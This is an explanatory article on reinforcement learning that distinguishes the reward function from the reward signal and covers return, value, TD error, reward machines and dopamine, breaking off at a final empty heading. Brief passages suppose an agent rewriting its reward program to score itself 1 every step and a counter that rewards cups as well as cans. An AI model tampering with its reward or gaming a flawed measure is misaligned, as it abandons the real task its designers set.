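# The reward function and the reward signal in reinforcement learning

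## What are the parts of a reinforcement learning system, and which of them is called the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, something evaluates what happened and returns a number, and the program uses that number to change how it acts in future. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play backgammon, Atari video games and Go, and to control robots. The rule that converts what happened into a number is the *reward function*. The numbers, one at each time step, make up the *reward signal*. Much of the literature calls both of them "the reward", which is harmless as long as the rule is simple and the equipment works, but causes confusion when someone asks what a trained system is aiming at, or whether it could obtain the number without doing the task.

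The vocabulary comes from the psychology of animal learning, where reinforcement means an event that follows a response and makes the response more likely to recur in the same situation. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces the simplest algorithms back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", under which the tendency to produce an action grows stronger if the action leads to a satisfactory state of affairs. Psychologists do not use the term "reinforcement learning". The computer scientist Marvin Minsky was an early user of it, in 1961, and a few engineers used it after him.

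### One turn of the loop

A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. A counter on the bin sends 1 to the robot's control program whenever a can drops in, and 0 at every other time step. This example adapts one from the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which a robot gets +1 for each can it collects. The textbook does not specify a device that counts the cans.

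The *agent* is the component that chooses actions and learns from the numbers. Here it is the control program, not the whole robot. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will. Here it includes the room, the cans, and the robot's own wheels, gripper and camera. By convention, the counter is usually part of the environment too.

At time step 0 the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, S₀. The robot's gripper is empty and a can lies across the room. The agent's *policy*, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, selects the action A₀, which is to drive to the can and pick it up. One time step later the agent receives a new state S₁, in which the robot is holding the can, and a number R₁, which is 0 because nothing has fallen into the bin. The agent then carries the can to the bin and receives another 0. It lets go, the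 can drops in, and the counter sends a 1. The whole run is S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, S₃. The reward for an action has the index of the following time step because it arrives with the next state. Other texts write the reward for A₀ as R₀, so readers who compare formulas across books have to allow for the shift.

At the end of the turn, the agent learns by adjusting its policy so that actions with good results become more likely and actions with poor results less likely. The number it learns from is a score and doesn't indicate which action would have been better. Barto therefore calls the component that evaluates the agent a *critic* rather than a "teacher", which in machine learning means a source that tells the agent what it should have done.

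A score can also come late. The 1 arrives after the robot opens its gripper, but the robot would never have received it without first driving to the can. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit is called the *credit assignment problem*. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, compares it to the problem facing a dog whose owner comes home, finds a mess and says "bad dog". The dog has to determine which of the things it did that day brought on the reprimand. Most algorithms deal with the delay by learning to predict future reward and using these predictions, called *values*, to judge actions before the reward arrives.

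### Markov decision processes and the return

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of sets of states, actions and possible rewards, and a dynamics function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In their book chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the office bin jams after fifty cans, for example, the state must include the number of cans already in it.

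Some tasks divide naturally into *episodes*, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, and then everything resets. Other tasks, such as the control of a chemical process, go on without a natural end. In both cases the agent's objective is to make the expected *return* as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, and usually a sum in which later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

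Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The can robot received rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If the episode ends there and γ is 0.9, the return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Each return equals the next reward plus γ times the next return, so working backwards gives the same answer, with G₂ = 1, G₁ = 0.9 and G₀ = 0.81.

Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to infinity without discounting, but with γ at 0.9 it adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. Discounting also makes later rewards count for less. One of the chapter's exercises describes a maze robot that receives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and does not improve however long it trains. Its return is 1 whether it escapes quickly or slowly. The office robot would have the same problem. Without discounting, its return is 1 whether the can drops on the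 third step or the thirtieth. With γ at 0.9, the returns are 0.81 and about 0.05.

A designer can often specify the same task with quite different rewards. The chapter describes two versions of a task in which the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. In one, the reward is +1 for every step without a failure, so the return is the number of steps until the pole falls. In the other, which uses discounting, the reward is −1 for each failure and 0 otherwise. In both versions, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

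### Four things with one name

In the office, "the reward" could mean any of four things. The first is the can landing in the bin, which is an event in the world. The second is the counter, which is the critic in this system. A critic is any device, person or program that evaluates what happened and emits a number. The third is the reward function that the counter implements, R(s, a, s′), which maps a state, an action and the next state to a number. Here it gives 1 if a can enters the bin between s and s′, and 0 otherwise. When the number depends only on the state, or only on the state and action, the notation shortens to R(s) or R(s, a). The fourth is the reward signal that the counter emits, the sequence R₁, R₂, R₃, which was 0, 0, 1 in the run above.

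The can and the counter are physical objects, so somebody can crush the can or take it home, and the counter can break. The reward function is a mathematical object with no location, so it cannot break, and it assigns a number even to a can that nobody will ever drop. The reward signal is physical and travels along a particular route at a particular time. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, traces such a route for an imagined agent that makes paperclips. At every time step, a sensor at the production site counts the clips and sends the count to the agent's computer, where it is stored in a set of input registers. The agent's program reads the contents of those registers.

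Barto acknowledges that the literature usually calls the critic's output a "reward", but he recommends "reward signal" because psychologists and neuroscientists already distinguish the two. He cites the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who defines a reward as any object or event that makes us "come back for more". A reward signal is what reward neurons in the brain produce. In this usage, the can is the reward and the number is the reward signal. The critic corresponds to a part of the animal's nervous system, and its output corresponds to the output of a brain reward system.

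Biologists need the distinction because no physical property of an object marks it as rewarding. Schultz (2015) points out in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that the eye has receptors for light, but no receptor captures reward as such. A dog senses a sausage's smell, taste and texture, but we can tell that the sausage is a reward only because the dog approaches it and comes back for another. In *Reward*, Schultz (2015) concludes that the brain has to construct its reward signals itself. The can robot is simpler in this respect because an engineer can open the counter and look up what it responds to. But the can is no more rewarding in itself than the sausage is, since the same can would produce no reward with a different counter at the bin.

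In engineering, a reward function is a mapping to numbers, but in Schultz's neuroscience work "reward functions" are the jobs that rewards do: they produce learning, attract approach and guide choice, and evoke positive emotions. "Critic" also has two meanings, both within engineering. It can mean the source of the reward signal, such as the counter at the bin, or, in *adaptive critic* methods, a component inside the agent that learns to predict return. Barto notes that the first kind of critic sends a signal at every time step, but a signal of zero means "no reward" because it adds nothing to the return. The robot that carried its can across the office therefore received three reward signals but only one reward.

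### One function, many signals

The reward function assigns a number to every combination of state, action and next state. The reward signal is the sequence of those numbers produced as the robot acts, so it also depends on the policy. Suppose the robot runs for three steps under each of two policies, with the same counter at the bin. The signal is 0, 0, 1 if the policy is to fetch the can, and 0, 0, 0 if the policy is to wait by the window. The reward function is the same in both runs, but the robot's behaviour determines which of its values appear in the signal.

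Different functions can also produce the same signal. If the counter is a light beam across the mouth of the bin, it registers a coffee cup as readily as a can. The designer's *intended reward function* scores cans, but the *implemented reward function*, the one the counter computes, scores any object. As long as the robot drops only cans, both functions give 0, 0, 1, and you can't tell from the log which one the counter computes. When the robot drops a cup, the intended function gives 0 and the implemented function gives 1.

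The textbook's *recycling robot*, which collects cans, is a small enough example to count what a reward signal leaves out. The agent sees only whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. That makes ten combinations of state, action and next state, three of which have probability zero. One of the remaining seven, in which the robot searches on a low battery, runs flat and needs rescuing, has a reward of −3. A robot that starts with a high battery and always waits stays in the same state forever, because waiting uses no charge. Its signal gives information about the reward for only one of the seven combinations, which is the number of cans people bring while it waits. The signal would be the same if the reward for needing a rescue were −3,000 instead of −3.

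*Reinforcement Learning Problem* makes this ignorance part of the task's definition. The agent knows at the start which states and actions are possible, but not the dynamics or the reward function, and at each step it observes only the current state and the reward. One of the section's examples is a world of six states with a cliff, where falling carries a penalty of 100. A short route runs past the cliff, and a longer, safer one goes around it. An agent that always took the safe route would receive the same signal as in a world where falling carried no penalty.

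How much of the reward function the signal reveals depends on how many states the environment has. The recycling robot has only seven possible transitions, so a learner that explored for long enough would go through each of them many times and could estimate its reward. A robot with a camera has far more possible states than it could visit in its working life. Its signal leaves out most of the function's values, and in unvisited states the agent has to generalise from those it has visited.

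### Reward as a random variable

So far the state, the action and the next state have fixed the reward exactly. Sutton and Barto allow for more. In their notation capital letters stand for random variables and small letters for the values these can take, so that Rₜ is the reward at time t, whatever it turns out to be, and r is some particular number. The next state and the reward come as a pair from the single distribution p(s′, r | s, a). What other authors call the reward function then appears as an average that one can calculate from p:

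r(s, a) = E[Rₜ | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a] = Σ r · p(s′, r | s, a)

The sum runs over every next state s′ and every possible reward r.

To see the formula at work, give the can robot a clumsy gripper and an ageing counter. When the robot lets go of a can above the bin, the can goes in with probability 0.8 and otherwise bounces onto the floor. The counter registers nine in ten of the cans that go in. There are three possible outcomes:

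- can in the bin, reward 1: probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- can in the bin, reward 0: probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- can on the floor, reward 0: probability 0.20

The expected reward r(s, a) for letting go is therefore 1 × 0.72 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.72. The expected reward given the next state as well, r(s, a, s′), is the part of r(s, a) that comes from s′ divided by the probability of s′. For a can in the bin this is 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9, and for a can on the floor it is 0. The robot will never receive 0.72 or 0.9, because every reward in its signal is 0 or 1. It could even drop its first two cans into the bin and receive 0 both times.

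The first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook gave only the average, or expected, rewards. In the preface to the second edition, they call this a weakness because expected rewards are enough for dynamic programming, which computes a good policy from a known model of the environment, but not for reinforcement learning. A learning agent receives individual rewards one at a time, without access to their average, and has to cope with their variation.

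### How the textbooks use the terms

The field has no single convention for what "reward" refers to. Holtman observes that many texts define both a reward function and a reward signal, and that some treat the two as identical and others treat them as fundamentally different. In texts that separate them, the signal may give only limited or even distorted information about a "true" reward function, which represents the goals that people really have for the agent. Holtman instead treats the reward function as a detector, a mechanism that computes the signal from sensor readings.

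Recent texts support him. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates the terms with the equation rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ), where the reward signal rₜ that the agent receives is the output of the reward function at one moment. It also states that the signal depends solely on the reward function, but this is true only for a given state and action, since the policy strongly affects which states and actions occur. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) first presents r(s, a) as the reward that the agent receives and then defines it as the mean of the rewards it might receive. These two descriptions agree for a reliable counter but not for the ageing one. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the reward function as providing the numerical signal, and soon afterwards warns against a poorly conceived "reward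 signal" in a passage about how to design the function.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) explicitly departs from the standard picture. In its model, the environment sends the agent an observation but no separate reward. A function r computes the reward from the history so far, the latest action and the new observation. For an agent that plays an arcade game, the reward might be the change in the score on the screen. The observation can also include a reward signal, in which case r returns that signal.

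Even Sutton and Barto, in the standard textbook, use "reward signal" in two senses. They mostly use it for the numbers the agent receives, but they also write that reward signals may be stochastic functions of the state and the action, where the term refers to the function that produces those numbers.

| Text | Term for the rule | Term for the number | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | expected reward, r(s, a) | reward or reward signal, Rₜ | The rule is the average of the number |
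| Barto | reward function | reward signal | The critic implements the function and emits the signal |
| *Reinforcement Learning Problem* | reward function, R(s, a) | reward | The agent observes the number and starts without the rule |
| Lu and colleagues | reward function of history, action and observation | reward, Rₜ₊₁ | The rule computes the number from what the agent observes |
| *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* | reward function, r | reward signal, rₜ | The number is the rule's output at time t |
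| *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* | reward function, r(s, a) | reward | The rule gives the mean of the number |
| *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* | reward function | reward signal | Near-synonyms |

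## Is the reward function part of the agent or part of its environment?

In the office example, the counter is mounted on the bin, so it is clearly not part of the agent. Suppose an engineer replaces the counter with a program on the robot's own computer. The program uses the robot's camera to detect when a can drops into the bin, and outputs a 1 each time. The robot now computes its own reward, so it is less obvious whether the reward function is part of the agent or part of its environment.

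*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. The camera program is therefore part of the environment, because the learning program can influence its output by carrying a can to the bin but cannot set the output to 1 directly. An animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are outside the agent for the same reason. Sutton and Barto accept that learning systems presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they still count the computation as external because it defines the agent's task. If the agent could choose its own reward, it would have no task, since it could give itself a 1 at every step without moving any cans. The rule assumes that the agent cannot rewrite the program that computes its reward, which is not true of every system.

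The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still find the task hard, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. Even if the engineer gave the learning program the camera program's source code, the robot would still have to find the cans.

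The boundary also depends on how the actions are defined. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torques on the tyres, or decisions about where to go, and each choice leaves a different amount of machinery outside the agent. One robot can contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of another's state. The agent in the textbook's recycling robot makes only high-level choices, so the software that steers the wheels is part of the agent's environment. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as external to the agent wherever the boundary is drawn.

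### Internal and external environments

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, calls the standard diagram of agent and environment "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate it to animals. Readers who take "agent" to mean a whole animal will conclude that reward comes from the outside world, as a biscuit does. The paper divides the environment in two, which doesn't change the mathematics. The *external environment* is the world beyond the organism. The *internal environment*, which includes the critic, is everything inside the organism except the agent, the component that learns from reward. Sensations pass from the external environment to the internal one, which supplies the agent with states and reward signals. The agent returns decisions, and the muscles turn these into actions.

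In the rebuilt can robot, the room and the cans form the external environment. The battery gauge, the gripper and the camera program form the internal environment. Only the learning program is the agent. Its decisions need not produce movement. Barto points out that an agent this narrowly defined can also act on its internal environment, for example by triggering the release of a hormone.

On this view, all reward signals originate inside the organism, but their causes can be external, like a pat on the head, internal, like a memory, or both, like a drink of water when thirsty. Barto writes the state as a pair, the organism's internal state and the state of its surroundings, and the reward function can depend on both. For example, the same food produces a different signal in a hungry animal than in a full one.

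Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that this division does not separate intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity, from extrinsic motivation, such as working for food, because most reward signals draw on information from both sides. Their example is a scheme by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent receives reward when its predictions improve. The reward depends on both events in the world and the state of the agent's prediction mechanism. The agent changes that mechanism whenever it learns, which makes the boundary rule somewhat harder to apply. But the agent still cannot choose the reward, because its predictions improve only if it finds something it can learn to predict.

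### The critic and the adaptive critic

When the environment is divided in this way, the adaptive critic, which predicts return, stays inside the agent. It revises its predictions as reward signals arrive. The critic that supplies those signals does not learn from them. Evolution has fixed its function in an animal, and the engineer has fixed it in the can robot.

After the robot has delivered a few cans, its adaptive critic predicts a higher return when the gripper holds a can than when it is empty. Picking up a can raises the prediction, so the learning algorithm reinforces that action at once, even though the critic has sent only a 0. This mimics what psychologists call *secondary reinforcement*, in which a stimulus that has repeatedly preceded a reward becomes rewarding itself.

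Disconnecting the camera program shows how the two critics differ. The reward signal drops to 0 immediately, but the adaptive critic keeps predicting reward for a while. Its predictions decline only as can after can brings no reward. Secondary reinforcers in animals fade in the same way if the primary reward stops following them.

### The case for putting reward in the agent

Some researchers think that the textbook is wrong to place reward in the environment. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post, credits this view to the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg and to Hadi Vafaii. On this view, a brain has to infer what is in the world from electrical impulses. Photons exist outside the head, but the brain constructs colour. Reward is similar, because the world contains food and cans but no numbers, and the agent has to work out how good an outcome is from the changes it observes. The mechanism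 that turns observations into reward should therefore be part of the agent. The post adds that rewards for curiosity or surprise do not resolve the problem, because they come entirely from the agent, which contradicts the assumption that reward comes from the environment.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". If it means the whole animal, then Goldberg and Vafaii are right about where the computation happens, and Barto and his co-authors agree with them. If it means only the learning component, then that component receives its reward from outside itself, and curiosity does not violate that assumption. The argument from perception also doesn't answer the textbook's reason for placing reward outside the agent, which is that the agent cannot change it at will. A person's brain constructs colour, but the person cannot decide to see grass as red. Similarly, an animal's brain can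 construct its reward signals without letting the animal choose whether hunger is pleasant.

The objection is stronger against the notation R(s, a, s′), in which the function takes the true state of the world as input. No physical critic has access to that state. The camera program scores images, so it will miss a can that drops in while somebody is standing in front of the bin.

Lu and colleagues, whose environment sends observations but no reward, avoid the problem. They describe the environment's behaviour with a function ρ(o | h, a), the probability of observation o after history h and action a. Their reward function is separate from it and represents the agent's preferences:

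Rₜ₊₁ = r(Hₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

Here Hₜ is the history of actions and observations up to time t. This is close to what Goldberg and Vafaii ask for, since r depends only on what the agent has done and seen. However, the designer still chooses r, so the agent does not pick its own goals.

### What depends on the choice

For most learning algorithms, nothing does. *Q-learning*, a standard method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates the estimate:

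Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is taken over the actions b available in the next state. The reward r enters the formula as a number, so the update is the same whether r arrives by cable from the bin or from a function in the same program. Barto and colleagues note that most algorithms assume nothing about the reward function except perhaps that its values are bounded.

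Theoretical results can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers systems with a pre-processing step that a researcher can assign to either the agent or the environment. Suppose that software shrinks a robot's camera images before the learning program receives them. If the software belongs to the environment, two images that shrink to the same picture are a single state with a single optimal value, but if it belongs to the agent, they are two states whose optimal values may differ. The robot behaves identically under both descriptions, yet the same mathematical analysis can give different performance guarantees. The paper therefore analyzes a representative algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, in a way that does not depend on the boundary.

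The largest practical difference is whether the agent can run the reward function itself or only receives its output. One of Lu and colleagues' examples is an environment of biased coins, in which each action tosses one coin and the observation is heads or tails. Suppose there are two coins and the reward is 1 for heads. After ten tosses each, the first has landed heads seven times and the second four times, so the agent prefers the first. The designer then changes the reward function to give 1 for tails instead. An agent that remembers its observations and can run the new function rescores the old tosses, gets average rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and switches to the second coin without another toss. An agent that stored only its rewards has averages of 0.7 and 0.4 from the old function, so it has to start tossing again.

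### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) developed this advantage into a set of learning methods. They observe that researchers usually treat the reward function as a black box, even though somebody had to program it and could show the agent the code. Their *reward machine* is a way of writing the function so that the agent can use its structure. It is a finite state machine, so it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when particular events occur.

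One of their tasks takes place on a grid that represents an office building. The agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine for this task starts in state u₀, which means "no coffee yet", and has a second state u₁, which means "coffee in hand". Each time step then runs as follows:

1. The agent moves from one square to another.
2. A labelling function reports which relevant events have just occurred, such as reaching the coffee, the office or a decoration.
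3. The machine changes state if the event calls for it. Coffee moves it from u₀ to u₁. A decoration ends the episode in either state, and the office ends it only in u₁.
4. The machine outputs a reward, which is 1 for reaching the office in u₁ and 0 in every other case.

A step into the office gives a reward of 1 if the agent has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward depends on more than the agent's position on the grid. The agent therefore learns a value for each action in each combination of grid square and machine state.

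Suppose the agent wanders into the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary learner records a reward of 0. An agent with access to the machine can also compute that the same step in u₁ would have earned 1 and ended the task, and it learns from both results. By the time it first picks up coffee, it has already partly learned the way to the office. This works because the machine's state affects only the reward, not how the agent moves, so the imagined experience is as accurate as the real one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method *counterfactual experiences for reward machines*.

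They tested it on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints, which had 1,000 time steps to run back and forth between two points. Each lap earned a reward of 1,000, minus a small penalty for using large forces. Over 20 runs, robots that learned from counterfactual experiences averaged 9 laps by the end of training. The same algorithm without those experiences did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. It also received the machine's current state as an input, so the extra experiences caused the gap. A third method trained a separate policy for each change of machine state and reached about 6 laps. Its robots ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot, while the 9-lap robots learned to slow down before the turn.

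The benefit depends on the task. In a second test, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 only for reaching one distant point, and counterfactual experiences did not reliably help. Replaying a step from another machine state helps little if the step would have earned no reward there either. The method also takes more computation, because in its simplest form it makes one update for every machine state at each step. And reward machines cannot express every reward function. They can represent any function that depends only on the current transition, but not, for example, one that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place.

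Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the reward function is still part of the environment, since the agent can run the machine but cannot edit it. The agent also reads the function as implemented, not as intended. For example, an agent that could read the light-beam counter's code would know that a coffee cup scores as well as a can without ever having dropped a cup.

### Fitness and reward

An engineer chooses the can robot's reward function, but no one chose an animal's. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, model its origin as a search with two levels. At the inner level, an agent spends its lifetime learning from a given reward function. At the outer level, a *fitness function* F scores the whole lifetime, as reproductive success does in nature, and the search keeps the reward function that leads to the highest average score:

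r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns with reward function r in an environment drawn at random from a range of environments. The agent learns only from r and never receives the fitness score.

In one experiment the agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The locations varied between lifetimes but stayed the same within each. Eating removed the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

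| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was nearly always hungry, so the top row mattered most. That row penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness was lower when the penalty was larger or smaller than 0.04.

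Singh and colleagues found a much larger gap in a later experiment, in which an agent searched three corridors for worms. It could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average, and an agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function gave a small weight to eating (0.147) and a large one to actions the agent had not recently taken in its current location (0.989), and the agent using it ate about 409. The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model of the world wrongly predicted food in places where it had eaten before. The reward for novelty kept the agent moving despite the same faulty model. This reward depended on a record of past actions, which Singh and colleagues place in the agent's internal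 environment.

Part of this result is true by definition. The search includes the fitness-based function, so the winner can never have lower expected fitness. The experiments also show how large the gap is and that it arose because the agents were limited. Reward for eating alone would have been enough if the agents had had a long enough life, a stable environment and a learning method sure to find the best policy. The worlds were tiny, and the researchers chose which features the reward functions could use, so we can infer little from the results about how far reward and fitness diverge in real animals.

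The findings seem to conflict with *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which advises rewarding a chess program only for winning. A program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Penalizing thirst likewise rewards a subgoal. Singh, Lewis and Barto could do this safely because they measured the fitness that each candidate reward function produced. Some of the 3,240 functions did cause the failure the textbook warns about, making relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent stayed well watered but achieved low fitness.

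## How does reward differ from return, value, advantage and prediction error?

A chess program that is rewarded only for winning receives 0 when it captures its opponent's queen, even though its chances of winning have improved. A learning algorithm has to measure this improvement, and it does so with value, advantage and prediction error, which it calculates from reward. Like reward, each of these assigns a number to a state or an action, and people often confuse them.

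### Value and advantage

A return belongs to one particular run. *Value* is the return that the agent can expect before it knows how the run will go. Sutton and Barto define one value for states and another for actions:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Both averages are for an agent that follows a given policy. For q(s, a), the agent first takes action a, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy after that.

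If nothing ever goes wrong on the can robot's three-step route, every run has the same return, so the value of each state equals the return from that state. With γ at 0.9, the values are 0.81 at the start, 0.9 when the robot is holding the can and 1 when it is at the bin. These values depend on the policy. If the policy is to wait by the window, the starting state has a value of 0, even though the reward function is unchanged.

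In the textbook's golf example, every stroke has a reward of −1, wherever the ball lies. The value depends on the ball's position because it is minus the number of strokes still to come. For a golfer who uses only a putter, it is −1 on the green and −6 at the tee. In another example, an agent moves at random on a grid and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands near the edge. Leaving another gives a reward of 5, but that square's value is 5.3 because the agent lands somewhere better. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox compares the vocabulary of several fields and matches "utility" with return, but lists no counterpart for reward.

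The *advantage* of an action compares it with what the policy would normally do:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

If the policy is optimal, the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and any worse action has a negative advantage. Suppose the robot waits for one step at the start and then fetches the can as usual. Waiting brings a reward of 0 and leaves the robot where it was, so its action value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and its advantage is 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.081. Driving to the can brings the same immediate reward but has an advantage of 0.

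### Prediction error

An agent doesn't know the true values when it starts, so it keeps an estimate V and corrects it as it goes. After each step it calculates the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V(Sₜ) is the agent's estimate, before the step, of the return from Sₜ. Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) is a better-informed estimate of the same return because it includes a reward the agent has now received. The prediction error is the second estimate minus the first, and the agent moves V(Sₜ) towards the second estimate by some fraction of that error.

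Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home from work, where the rewards are the minutes that pass. You leave the office expecting to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later you reach your car, see that it is raining and expect to need another 35, so the error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10. The next errors are −5 because the highway is clear, +5 because you get stuck behind a truck on the next road, and +3 because you are behind it for longer than you thought. The errors add up to 13, which is the difference between the 43 minutes the trip takes and the 30 you first predicted.

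Now suppose the can robot starts with every estimate at 0 and corrects the whole of each error at once. Its errors over the first four runs are:

| Run | Fetching the can | Carrying it to the bin | Letting go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward signal is 0, 0, 1 in every run, but the prediction error matches it only in the first run. By the fourth run the robot's predictions are correct, so the 1 from the counter produces an error of 0. If the counter then fails and sends a 0, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

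With the clumsy gripper and the ageing counter, the TD error never settles at 0. Letting go produces a reward of 1 with probability 0.72. If the run ends there either way, the value of standing at the bin is 0.72, and the TD error is 0.28 when the reward is 1 and −0.72 when it is 0. These errors average to 0, which is the advantage of letting go. When the value estimates are correct, the advantage of any action is its average TD error.

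### Dopamine

Neuroscientists had to draw the same distinction in the brain. Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release across large areas of the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats worked hard for electrical stimulation of particular sites in the brain, and later research showed that the most effective sites excite dopamine pathways. The traditional view was that dopamine neurons broadcast a reward signal.

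In experiments that Sutton and Barto describe, Schultz's laboratory recorded from these neurons in monkeys in the 1980s and early 1990s. In one, a monkey reached into a covered bin that usually held a morsel of food. Many of the neurons fired in a short burst when its hand touched the food, but not when it touched only the wire that held the food or found the bin empty. In another, monkeys learned to press a lever when a light came on, for a drop of apple juice. At first the neurons responded to the juice. After training, many responded to the light instead. The experimenters then added a cue that showed which of two levers to press, one second before the signal to move, and the bursts shifted to that cue. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, many neurons fired below their normal rate shortly after the juice would have arrived.

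The juice was the same throughout, so neurons that signalled reward should have kept firing when it arrived. The TD error fits the recordings better. In the robot's table, it moves from the end of the route to the beginning and disappears at the reward once the robot predicts that reward. It goes negative when an expected reward doesn't come. It also explains why the neurons kept responding to the earliest cue, which nothing had predicted. For the robot, such a cue might be a can that somebody leaves in the room at a random moment. If cans are so rare that the value of an empty room stays close to 0, seeing one produces an error of about 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, even in an experienced robot.

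In 1996, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski explicitly hypothesized that one function of the bursts is to deliver the error between an old and a new estimate of future reward. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so they modeled the firing rate as the error plus a background rate. A year later, Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the recordings with the theory in *Science*.

The hypothesis also accounts for the evidence behind the older view. In many algorithms the TD error is the *reinforcement signal*, the number that determines how the policy and the estimates change. An artificial burst of dopamine should therefore strengthen whatever an animal has just done, as stimulation did in Olds and Milner's rats. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues used light to trigger bursts in rats when an expected reward failed to come and the neurons would normally have paused. The rats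 kept responding when they would otherwise have stopped. Sutton and Barto point out that such experiments show that the bursts reinforce behaviour, but not that they have the specific form of a TD error.

Some findings do not fit the theory that dopamine neurons signal TD error. If juice comes early, the simplest version of the theory predicts a burst of activity when it arrives and a dip at the usual time, when the expected juice fails to arrive. Hollerman and Schultz found the burst in 1998 but no dip. Modellers can explain this by assuming that an early reward cancels the expectation of the later one, but Sutton and Barto acknowledge other discrepancies that are harder to explain. A single TD error would also require all dopamine neurons to fire more or less together, and newer evidence indicates that groups of these neurons respond differently depending on where they send their signals.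 The role of dopamine in punishment is still controversial.

If the bursts are errors, the reward signal must be somewhere else, and Sutton and Barto doubt that any single neuron carries it. They treat Rₜ as a summary of many signals from different parts of the brain. They also compare the brain to an *actor–critic* network, in which the critic receives the reward signal and computes δ. The actor selects the actions and receives δ, but not the reward signal directly. Both learn from δ, but the critic learns to bring it closer to 0 and the actor learns to make it as positive as possible.

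### Defining the task and guiding learning

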